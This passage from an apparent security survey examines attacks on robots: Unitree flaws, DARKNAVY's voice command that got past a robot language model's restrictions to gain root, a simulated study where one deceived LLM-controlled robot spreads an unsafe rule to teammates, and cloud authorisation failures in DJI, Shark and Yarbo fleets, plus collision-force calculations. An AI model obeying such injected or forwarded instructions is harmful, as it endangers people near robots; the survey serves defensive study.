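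Severity scores do not reflect this spread. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth attack 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. That version has entries for harm to systems beyond the flawed one, but VulnCheck set them all to "none". The local-network flaw scores higher, at 8.7, although Laflamme's demonstration of spread started over Bluetooth.

### How the second robot was reached at GEEKCon

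A demonstration at the security contest GEEKCon in 2025 appeared to go further. Researchers from DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over an internet-connected robot by speaking to it and then used it to infect a second robot that was offline. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that this took less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, a robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

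Accounts differ on how the attack crossed from one robot to the other. Fanatical Futurist says it used NFC, the radio link in contactless bank cards. iHLS's *This Robot Attack Didn’t Need the Internet in Order to Spread*, which relies on another news site, mentions only "short-range wireless signals". If the attack used NFC, which works over a few centimetres, the robots would almost have had to touch.

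DARKNAVY's account of its work on Unitree humanoids makes NFC less likely. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu, Xu and Xiao), the summary of a talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, lists Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and LoRa as the routes open to an attacker nearby. LoRa is a low-power radio that can reach much further than Bluetooth. "NFC" may be a mistranslation of a Chinese phrase for short-range radio. But the summary doesn't describe one robot infecting another either, so Bluetooth or LoRa is only the best guess. A worm might spread between buildings over LoRa but could hardly cross a room over NFC.

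The summary gives better evidence for the first step. With one spoken or typed sentence, the researchers got past the restrictions on the robot's language model and gained root access. The attacks on language models in the previous section made the model choose a harmful action. Here the model was only a way into the computer, and its refusals no longer mattered once the researchers were inside. By combining this method with a flaw in Unitree's cloud, they could watch live camera video from any Unitree robot connected to the internet and control its speaker.

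Robots from more than one maker have these weaknesses. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), Xiao Xuangan of DARKNAVY reports that the team took control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, a Unitree competitor, in an hour.

### One robot that misleads a team

When language models control a team of robots, an attacker may be able to spread an instruction among them without changing any robot's software. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (May 2026). In their simulated teams, each robot had its own language model, and the robots coordinated by sending one another text messages. The attacker could talk to only one robot and had no access to the models.

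The attack worked in stages. The attacker first won the trust of the entry robot and got it to accept a made-up coordination rule. That robot passed the rule to its teammates, who passed it on in turn, and the harmful actions followed once the rule had spread. The teams did three jobs:

- In a warehouse, the robots had to patrol without leaving their zones.
- In a hospital, they had to stay out of private areas and keep their cameras off there.
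- In an escort, they had to keep formation around a robot with dangerous cargo.

The researchers counted 832 unsafe events. The entry robot triggered 320 of them directly, and the other 512 (61.5%) followed a message that another robot had forwarded. In 86 cases the influence travelled at least five steps. A hospital that monitored only the robot the stranger spoke to would therefore miss most of the violations.

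For the warehouse, Huang and colleagues compared five models. The security score measures how well a robot resisted harmful requests in a separate test.

| Model | Security score (0–100) | Infectiousness (0–1) | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 0.69 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 0.52 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

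GPT-5.1, the newest model in the comparison, resisted every harmful request in the separate security test, but its teams still spread the attack, and in the fewest rounds. A capable model may be better at following a teammate's instructions. Like all language models, it also has trouble telling an authorised order from a stranger's.

The measures are easy to misread. The infectiousness formula gives extra weight to violations that arrive through several robots, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the robots misbehaved. Obedience, which reached 1.00 for Kimi K2 in the escort task, counts only the requests that the entry robot accepted. A robot that refused nine requests but accepted and carried out a tenth would score 1.00. The stealthiness score is the share of all messages that the robots sent one another, so a team whose robots message one another more counts as stealthier. It does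 not measure whether a supervisor would have noticed the attack.

The experiments also probably involved no real robots. The set-up mentions physical tests with Unitree's software, but according to the ethics statement, all experiments were confined to simulation. The results are good evidence that language models pass on bad instructions, but weak evidence about what would happen in a real warehouse, where a robot's controller might keep it inside its zone regardless of the messages it received.

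### A hacking agent on board the G1

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, including Makris and Finisterre, used a Unitree G1 humanoid to test how far a compromised robot could attack a network from the inside. They installed CAI, an AI agent, on the robot's own processor and had the agent look for ways to attack Unitree's cloud.

The agent listed the robot's live connections and the services it could reach from the robot. It tried to log in anonymously to the servers that collect the robot's status reports, but was refused. It then prepared logins with the robot's own credentials, but for ethical reasons the team did not use them. It also listed possible attacks through Bluetooth, the status messages, the video link and the update system.

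The agent mapped a network and prepared to enter it, but never got into another machine. It is unknown whether the prepared logins would have given it more access than an ordinary robot has. The researchers also write that the agent triggered no defences, but this is a modest achievement, since a few failed logins from a genuine robot could look like a fault.

The paper's larger claim is that a G1 could carry an attack into "air-gapped" facilities, which have no connection to outside networks, and move from machine to machine there. The team inferred this from the robot's mobility and flaws but did not test it. A test would need a robot inside a facility with an isolated network and a target for which the robot has no credentials. The robot would also have to find a way onto the network, perhaps through a poorly protected radio link.

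The agent depends on a large language model, and the most capable models need far more memory than the 8 gigabytes in the computer the team used. Without an internet connection, the agent would have to use a much weaker model, or the attacker would have to prepare every step in advance. Neither limitation rules out the attack, but the experiment gives no evidence about how well it would work.

A hacked laptop could also have scanned the network, but the G1 has credentials for the maker's cloud and can go where a laptop doesn't. Makris worried about robots in such places when he learned that police in Nottinghamshire, in the United Kingdom, were testing a Go2. He told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn them before he published UniPwn, and that they ignored him.

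### Did the G1 spy on its owners?

The same study is the source of a widely repeated claim that the G1 secretly sends sound and pictures to China. For ten minutes on 9 September 2025, the team recorded the robot's outgoing reports before they were encrypted. The robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds. Each contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of running services, and the load on the computer.

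None of that is sound or video. The researchers list microphones, a camera and a laser scanner whose data circulates inside the robot, and they argue that these channels could be used for surveillance. But they write that they could not confirm this because their inspection was limited. They are less careful in the abstract, where they call the robot a "trojan horse".

The longer report on the same robot, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), goes further, stating in its abstract that the data sent to external servers included audio and visual data. By May 2026, Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) stated that researchers had demonstrated covert transmission of audio, video and spatial data. IEEE Spectrum had kept closer to the evidence, writing that the transmissions could include such data.

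One figure in the shorter paper leaves open the possibility that the robot sent more data than its reports contain. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, but the paper gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or it may include traffic that the team didn't decode. If sustained, it would be enough for compressed video of modest quality. A longer recording of the whole connection could settle the question, but the paper doesn't contain one.

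The robot certainly sent joint data every five minutes, which could show when somebody was using it, and the study found no notice telling the owner about these reports. There is much stronger evidence that a stranger can spy through a Unitree robot than that Unitree does. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot's internal sound, video and laser data travelled unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could listen in. DARKNAVY's researchers later obtained a live camera picture through their attack.

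### Locked doors

Many robots need a person to open locked doors for them. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested whether people would. They placed a small wheeled robot at the entrance of a Harvard University dormitory, where residents need a card to get in. A researcher steered the robot remotely and made it ask passers-by for help. In one version, it was disguised as a delivery robot for an invented food company.

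| Request | People asked | Helped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | Individuals | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% |
| To enter | Individuals | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4–46% |
| To enter | Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 42–92% |
| To enter, as a food delivery robot | Individuals | 16 of 21 (76%) | 53–92% |

Disguising the robot with food had the clearest effect. Most individuals turned the plain robot away, while most let in the one with food, and the intervals for the two rates do not overlap. Groups were also more helpful than people on their own, perhaps because they felt safer. The difference between letting the robot out and letting it in could easily be due to chance. Some participants said afterwards that they had wondered whether the robot carried a bomb, and most of those had still let it in.

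These results come from students at one university, and each condition had only 10 to 21 trials. The closest thing to a replication took place at an office building in Ghent, Belgium. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, a paper on how someone could hack a social robot to exploit people's trust in it. The robot asked staff whether it could follow them through a secure door. According to the security company Kaspersky, which worked with the researchers, 40% unlocked the door and held it open. Staff were more willing to accept the robot when it carried a pizza box.

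Kaspersky reports around 50 participants for the whole study, which included other tests. Even if all 50 had taken part in the door test, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure would be about 26% to 55%. The Ghent team fairly called its work a proof of concept. It supports the dormitory findings that a good share of people open the door and that a delivery makes the robot more acceptable. Neither experiment shows that a robot gets in more often than a person carrying the same pizza box, who would be cheaper to send.

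### Personal questions and bad advice

The Ghent researchers also had the robot chat with people and work in questions about their date of birth, first car or favourite colour, details that websites often use for password resets. Kaspersky reports that the robot got personal information from all but one participant, at about one item per minute. The rate might be lower at home or at work, since the study participants had no particular reason to be on guard. However, a companion robot would have far more time, and its owner already talks to it.

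*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a larger experiment with similar results. Aroyo and colleagues had 61 people play a treasure hunt with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The robot asked personal questions, offered hints and finally suggested that the players gamble their winnings. Players tended to come to trust the robot, disclose information to it and follow its suggestions. The stakes were low, and the players may have treated the gamble as part of the game.

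People may also follow a robot when their safety is at stake. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers filled a building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm while participants were inside with a guide robot. All 26 followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide them badly. Some may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, or expected the university researchers to keep them safe. The result still suggests that an attacker who controls a guide robot could send people the wrong way without touching them.

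The robots in these studies were mostly unfamiliar to the people they met. Staff would probably question a familiar robot less, and some robots don't need anyone to let them in. An intruder who controls the hospital delivery robot described earlier can open any door the robot is authorized to open.

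## Injury measurements and accident records

A robot arm hits just as hard whether a worn relay, a careless programmer or an intruder set it moving. Collision measurements and accident records can therefore help show whether an intruder who can move a robot could also hurt someone, a question the laboratory assessments left open.

### From speed to force

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits how hard a collaborative robot may bump into or press on a worker. In 2025 ISO added its method and limits, unchanged, to an annex of ISO 10218-2, the ISO standard for industrial robot installations. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the model behind them.

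The limits are based largely on a study at the University of Mainz, which measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain in 29 regions of the body. Because the researchers pressed slowly, and people tolerate a short knock better than a long squeeze, the specification doubles the limit for contacts that last less than half a second.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. When the robot hits, it slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. The energy stored in the tissue is then:

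Energy = ½ × μ × v²

Here v is the robot's speed before contact and μ is the "reduced mass", the product of the two masses divided by their sum. It is always smaller than either mass, because a body part that moves away takes up less of the blow. A spring of stiffness k that holds this energy pushes back with a force of:

Peak force = v × √(μ × k)

Setting the peak force equal to the limit gives the highest speed at which the robot may meet that part of the body:

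Highest speed = force limit ÷ √(μ × k)

This formula includes only part of the robot's mass, because much of an arm hardly moves when the tip does. As a rule of thumb, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load.

### An arm meets a chest

ISO sells the full text of ISO/TS 15066, but several research papers reproduce its constants. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a sustained force limit of 140 newtons for the chest, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses the same mass for the chest. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the back of the hand, with a force limit of 280 newtons in the first half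 second and 140 after that. These match the hand values in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table.

An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load has an effective mass of 20 ÷ 2 + 5 = 15 kilograms. Its reduced mass with the chest is (15 × 40) ÷ (15 + 40), or about 10.9 kilograms. At 0.5 metres per second, the peak force is 0.5 × √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 261 newtons, just under the 280-newton limit for a brief contact. The arm would reach that limit at 0.54 metres per second.

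At 1 metre per second the force doubles to 522 newtons, nearly twice the limit. The energy in the tissue quadruples, from about 1.4 to 5.5 joules.

Speed affects the force of a collision much more than mass does. If the arm picked up 10 kilograms instead of 5, the force at a given speed would rise by only about 11%. Even an infinitely heavy robot would exert no more than 500 newtons on a freely moving chest at 0.5 metres per second, because the chest's own mass limits the force. An intruder who can remove a speed limit therefore gains more than one who can make the robot carry something heavy. The 15-kilogram effective mass is approximate. Zanella and colleagues note that the true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow, and that the rule of thumb usually errs on the safe side but not in every pose.

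In this example the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after first touch. Some robots stop when they sense a contact, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) they react too slowly to reduce that first peak much. The speed before contact decides the outcome, so protection depends on the speed limit, which may not hold against an intruder. In that paper, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a collision as if it were lighter, which allows it to move faster within the limits. If an intruder replaced the controller, the arm would respond with its full mass.

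### Pain, injury and crash tests

The limits mark where pain begins, which takes less force than injury. A robot that stays below them should not injure anyone in the kind of contact they cover. A force of 522 newtons on the chest could cause a bruise or something worse, and the model can't predict which. Zanella and colleagues write that accurate data on mild injuries are largely missing. Existing injury thresholds come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide more information about broken bones than about bruises. In skull tests, the energy needed to cause a fracture varied less than the peak force did. If energy is the better guide to serious injury, doubling a robot's speed is worse than the doubled force suggests, because it quadruples the kinetic energy.

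Robot researchers borrowed their first measure of serious injury, the Head Injury Criterion, from car safety. It raises the head's average acceleration during a blow to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the duration. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report that two early robotics papers entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity, which, because of the exponent, inflates a score about 300 times. The three researchers corrected the mistake and ran their own impact tests with a lightweight arm at a car crash-test facility. They also warned that even a light robot could be a serious threat if it pinned somebody against an obstacle, a danger that head acceleration doesn't capture.

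### The Figure AI allegations

The best-known claim about a humanoid robot's strength comes from a lawsuit against the US company Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

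According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel's complaint against Figure AI alleges that the company's F.02 robot produced more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull in impact tests, and that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Futurism and Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, both report that the punch left a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters of an inch but cites Futurism, so the larger figure is probably a copying error. Figure AI says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it will disprove the allegations in court.

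These remain one side's claims in a dispute over money. They are plausible, since a machine strong enough to do factory work may well be strong enough to break bones. But nobody can compare "double the force" with the ISO limits without knowing the speed, the part of the robot and the contact area. If the test data become public, they would help security analysts by showing what the motors can do without software limits.

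### Where the model stops applying

In the worked case, the chest could move away. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force when a person is trapped, but Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should also treat a pinned body part as immovable, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's effective mass. The table shows this calculation for the same arm, with the lower limit for sustained force used for anyone who is pinned.

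| Contact | Peak force at 0.5 m/s | Peak force at 1 m/s | Force limit | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 261 N | 522 N | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Chest, pinned | 306 N | 612 N | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 104 N | 208 N | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, pinned | 530 N | 1,061 N | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |

The highest speed at which a robot may hit a hand is ten times lower when there is a table behind the hand. In the industrial standard's reduced-speed mode, any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. At that speed this arm would press on a pinned hand with about 265 newtons, which is within the limit for the first half second but nearly twice the limit after that.

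The model behind these figures counts only the energy the arm has before contact and assumes that nothing pushes during contact. An arm under hostile control could keep driving into somebody who can't get away. This is not difficult to measure. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (peak pressure)* (2021) is a protocol for checking the force and pressure when an arm crushes a body part against an obstacle, and a security team could run a similar test on an arm it had taken over.

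The model also fails for sharp tools. For small contacts, the limit is on pressure, so the permitted force shrinks with the contact area. *Safe physical HRI* calculated a top speed of 0.42 metres per second for a 23.9-kilogram arm without a load, using the pressure limit over one square centimetre. The force limit alone would have allowed about 0.58 metres per second. A blade touches far less than a square centimetre. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which can exceed 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, with a foam ball that delivers the same energy at under 50. A weak arm that holds a screwdriver can be more dangerous than a strong one with a rounded gripper, which is the one physical point that the Alpha 2's tomato illustrates fairly well. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks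 whether a weak or force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable as a collaborative application, a question that the force limits can't settle.

The equations don't account for heat either. A welding torch or a pan of hot oil can burn someone at any speed. ISO (2025) leaves hazards such as welding and laser cutting to the designer of each application, and its standard for the robot itself excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids.

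The limits don't cover children. The Mainz volunteers were adults, and ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to people of all ages. A child is shorter, so an arm that would hit an adult's chest may hit a child's face. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm in the worked case would exert about 253 newtons on a face, calculated with the adult constants, which is almost four times the 65-newton limit. According to *Safe physical HRI*, the specification doesn't allow a moving robot to touch the head at all. For robots in homes, IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that ISO's proposed update of its standard for personal care robots sets no such limits.

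The robot could also knock someone over. The 80-kilogram delivery robot discussed earlier carries 90 joules at 1.5 metres per second. In the model, a person's chest would absorb only about 30 of them. The other 60 would remain as kinetic energy, with the robot and the person moving forward together at 1 metre per second. If a frail patient then fell, the fall may cause more injury than the collision.

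A humanoid can also fall on someone. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the ground would release about 470 joules by falling flat. That is 300 times the energy that the model allows a chest to absorb, although only part of it would reach a person underneath. The energy comes from the robot's height, so slower motors wouldn't reduce it. Cutting the power makes an arm safer but may make a balancing robot fall. Research on falls has mostly tried to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that changes how a humanoid lands, tested in over 5,000 falls. It cut the peak contact force by 68%, compared with a robot that continued to walk, by turning the body and putting out an arm to protect the head and hands. The measurements covered the forces on the robot, and the tests didn't include a person in the arm's path.

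### Deaths and injuries at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the matching descriptions to confirm the cases. In 32 of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and seven were mobile.

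At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was maintaining the robot. In 12 of the 17 such cases where the work was described, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne summarises earlier investigations of similar events. One worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when a moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed him. The US public health agency, CDC (1985), described a death in which the back of a robot and a fixed pole formed a "pinch point", the same situation as the pinned chest in the table.

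The count is uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports that NIOSH, the federal institute where Layne works, had previously identified at least 61 robot-related deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The two searches probably defined "robot" differently. Layne suspects an undercount because the census has no separate code for robots and because the search would have missed descriptions that mention only a "manipulator".

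Other records cover injuries that people survived. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues) analysed severe injury reports made to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and found 77 robot-related injuries from 2015 to 2022. It singled out finger amputations as the injury to prevent. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) assembled the largest set so far, with 1,076 claims. About 85% of them involved no more than seven days off work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for roughly half of the $8.3 million in costs.

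Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot's movement. In 202 of the Ohio claims the robot had no power, and 222 involved overexertion, such as a strained back from loading parts. The categories closest to what an intruder could cause are people struck by equipment (301 claims) and people caught in or crushed by it (144), which together make up about 41% of the total. In some of those cases the equipment may not have been the robot. The team classed three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but it used the word for tasks such as welding and handling materials, so the figure doesn't measure the danger of arms designed to work without a cage.

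Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The standards deal mostly with accidents, so a fall in accidents is not evidence that robots have become harder to misuse.

### The death at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA's car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, went into a fenced cell with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. A machine started up and a robotic arm struck her, causing fatal injuries.

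US law requires employers to cut the energy to machinery before anyone works on it, a procedure called lockout/tagout. Ajin had written such procedures, but for at least two years its supervisors had not enforced them effectively. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* states that in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells at least five times in front of supervisors without locking out the machines, and that supervisors did so themselves two other times. The U.S. Department of Labor (2016) cited Ajin for 23 violations. The company pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the rules, and the court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

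### From accidents to attacks

IOActive, which misdates the Ajin death to 2015, infers from it that if a robot that restarts by accident can kill someone, a deliberate attack could too. The physical part of this inference is sound. Elsea's death required a person within reach, a machine with power and a signal to start. An intruder in the controller could send that signal, and could perhaps also cause the sensor fault that brings a worker into the cell. Clearing faults is among the most common things people were doing when robots killed them. Nobody has tested such an attack on a working production line. Lockout would prevent both the attack and the accident, because a machine without power can't respond to commands.

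The accident figures are no guide to how often anyone would use a robot to hurt someone on purpose. That would depend on who wants to do so and whether they have an easier way.

The Ohio claims show how an attack could be recorded as an accident. Their coding system has a category for violence by other people, and at most 11 of the 1,076 claims can belong to it. But the coding relied on descriptions of one to three sentences, so a blow from a hijacked robot arm would be coded as contact with equipment unless someone had already discovered the intrusion. The national census removes brand names from its descriptions, so researchers who use them can't check whether the robots that killed people were models with known security flaws.

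## Flaws and incidents in robots already in use

Accident records rarely show an intruder's involvement, so most evidence about attacks on robots in homes, hospitals and workplaces comes from researchers who found they could access other people's robots and reported it. Reports of malicious use are much rarer. A few groups have also tried to count exposed robots and known flaws.

### One vacuum's login and thousands of homes

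A household robot and its owner's phone app each keep a connection open to the maker's cloud, which passes messages between them. The robot seldom accepts connections from the internet. Many makers use a messaging system called MQTT to pass messages between robot and app. Each robot reports its status on one channel and listens for commands on another, and a central server controls access to the channels.

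That server has to check who is connecting (authentication) and whether that person may use this particular robot's channels (authorisation). If the maker omits the second check, any customer's login works for every robot.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, discovered such a mistake in February 2026 while trying to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Each vacuum sent a message every three seconds that included its serial number and the rooms it was cleaning, according to the article excerpt on the blog exde601e (2026).

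Azdoufal could steer the vacuums, watch and listen through them, and see the floor plans they made. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor, this man remotely accessed thousands of them* states that he tested the steering and live video with a friend. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that he watched a journalist's vacuum clean the journalist's living room. His video tests were limited, but his laptop did receive status messages from thousands of strangers' homes.

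Tom's Hardware reported roughly 6,700 vacuums, which most outlets round up to 7,000, while TechSpot reported more than 10,000 devices. TechSpot's figure also includes DJI's portable power stations, which report to the same servers. All of these totals count devices that were in contact with the servers while Azdoufal was looking, so more Romos could be in use.

DJI could repair the fault on its servers without involving owners, but its first patch did not reach all of them. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed it, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. He also found at least two further weaknesses, one of which let him view his own vacuum's camera without the security code. The Verge withheld the details of another because it was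 so severe. DJI later promised him $30,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

### Shark's certificates

Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw on a larger scale. Each carried a digital certificate that identified it to the maker's cloud, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that the certificates' permissions were so broad that an attacker could use one taken from a single vacuum to send commands to others in the same AWS region. The researcher bought two vacuums and used the first to take over the second. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this gave access to the home map and Wi-Fi password stored on the second vacuum and, on models with a camera, to live video.

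The researcher tokay0 observed one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. A response shows that a device had the relevant feature switched on, which is weaker evidence than a takeover, and tokay0 took over only one device. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* quotes tokay0 as saying that the number of affected devices is difficult to estimate. The total could be higher than 674,000 because the count covered only one region.

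SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged the report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider. The researcher recorded a fix on 20 July. SharkNinja told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). Tom's Hardware points out that the company could make the change inside its own AWS account, without new firmware. Narrowing the permissions of so many devices takes some care, since a mistake could cut off customers. But the speed of the fix after publication suggests that the company could have acted months earlier.

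### Yarbo's mowers

Yarbo's robot mowers weigh over 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and could do more physical harm than most household robots. In May 2026, Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, published findings that included several separate security mistakes in them. All the robots had the same root password. Sims reports in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* that owners could change it, but the next firmware update restored the original. The robots also had a hidden remote-access channel for the company's engineers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) states that owners could not switch this channel off in the settings and that it survived a factory reset.

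Another flaw gave remote access to Yarbo's whole fleet. The company had built one login for its messaging server into its phone apps, and the server did not limit that login to particular robots. According to ZeroPath, an attacker with the login needed only a mower's serial number to start or stop it, change its direction or switch on its blades.

This mistake is worse than DJI's. DJI's servers could distinguish between customers, so the company could add an ownership check. Yarbo's server couldn't identify who was connecting because everyone used the same login, so a proper fix meant giving each robot its own credentials.

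Sims reports that Makris could see around 11,000 devices, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Fox News cites a figure of roughly 6,000 affected robots from the security report. Neither explains the difference. The higher number may include devices that were offline or appeared in the records only once.

In the demonstration mentioned earlier, Makris drove a mower in the United States from Germany while a consenting reporter lay on the ground in front of it. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes the mower climbing onto the reporter's chest. This is better evidence than a simulation because the mower was a customer's product and the commands passed through the manufacturer's real cloud. But Makris was trying not to hurt anyone, so the test isn't evidence of how often an attacker would manage to hit a person who could walk away.

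The location data was itself a danger. Sims reports that Makris found robots at businesses, universities and government buildings, and 12 within 3 kilometres of a major nuclear power plant. The Verge used the data to visit owners. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* describes one of them, a retired network architect who had put the mower on a separate guest network with its own filtering. This protected the other devices in the house but did not stop commands from reaching the mower through Yarbo's cloud, which the network had to allow for the mower to work with its app.

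Yarbo at first told Makris that it had deliberately built in remote access to help solve customers' problems. After the publicity, it confirmed the findings and apologised. The Verge (2026) reports that the company temporarily cut off remote access, promised a first set of updates within a week, and said that each device would in future have its own credentials. Cutting off access on the server protected the whole fleet at once. But the shared password and the hidden channel were on the robots themselves, and SlashGear reported that Yarbo had not yet patched the firmware.

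### Hospital robots in 2022

The oldest of these cases involves Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and supplies at hundreds of hospitals and closely resemble the delivery robot in the threat-model example. In April 2022, the hospital security company Cynerio published five flaws, which it named JekyllBot:5, in the server that directs the robots. Science Times (2022) reports that the worst flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and that some hospitals had exposed their robots to the internet.

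Cynerio said an attacker would have needed little skill, no special privileges and no help from a user. According to HIT Consultant (2022), an attacker could have used the robots to film patients, enter restricted areas or crash into staff or visitors, and could have used an administrator's browser to attack the hospital's other computers. Cynerio found no evidence that anyone had attacked a TUG, and none of these accounts describes a test in which a robot hit someone.

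HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, states that all versions of the affected server before 24 were vulnerable. Each hospital has its own server, so Aethon had to patch the robots at every customer hospital, and one patch involved replacing firmware. This took more work than updating a single cloud service would have, but having separate servers also meant that an attacker who broke into one hospital's server would not automatically have controlled the robots at another.

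### The missing ownership check

| Fleet | What the server accepted | What that opened | Where the maker made the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuums | A token from any one vacuum | Cameras, microphones and steering across the fleet | DJI's servers |
| Shark vacuums | A certificate from any one vacuum | Commands to other vacuums in the same region | SharkNinja's AWS account |
| Yarbo mowers | A login shared by all copies of the app, and a serial number | Cameras, movement and blades across the fleet | The servers first, then each robot |
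| Aethon TUG | For the worst flaw, no login at all | The robots of one hospital | Each hospital's server and robots |

DJI's and SharkNinja's clouds both checked who was connecting but failed to check which robots that customer owned. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, whom Rogerson quotes, called the Shark case a classic failure of authorisation rather than authentication. Unitree's cloud had the same gap, since it decrypted any G1's key for any account. Aethon's case fits less well because its worst flaw didn't require a login.

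bobdahacker, in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, describes another example, this time in robots from Pudu that carry food in restaurants. Pudu's service required a valid login but did not check whether its holder had any right to the robot. Customers also use these robots to deliver medicines in hospitals and documents in offices. The researcher reports that Pudu fixed the flaws only after hearing that its clients knew, among them the restaurant company Skylark Holdings.

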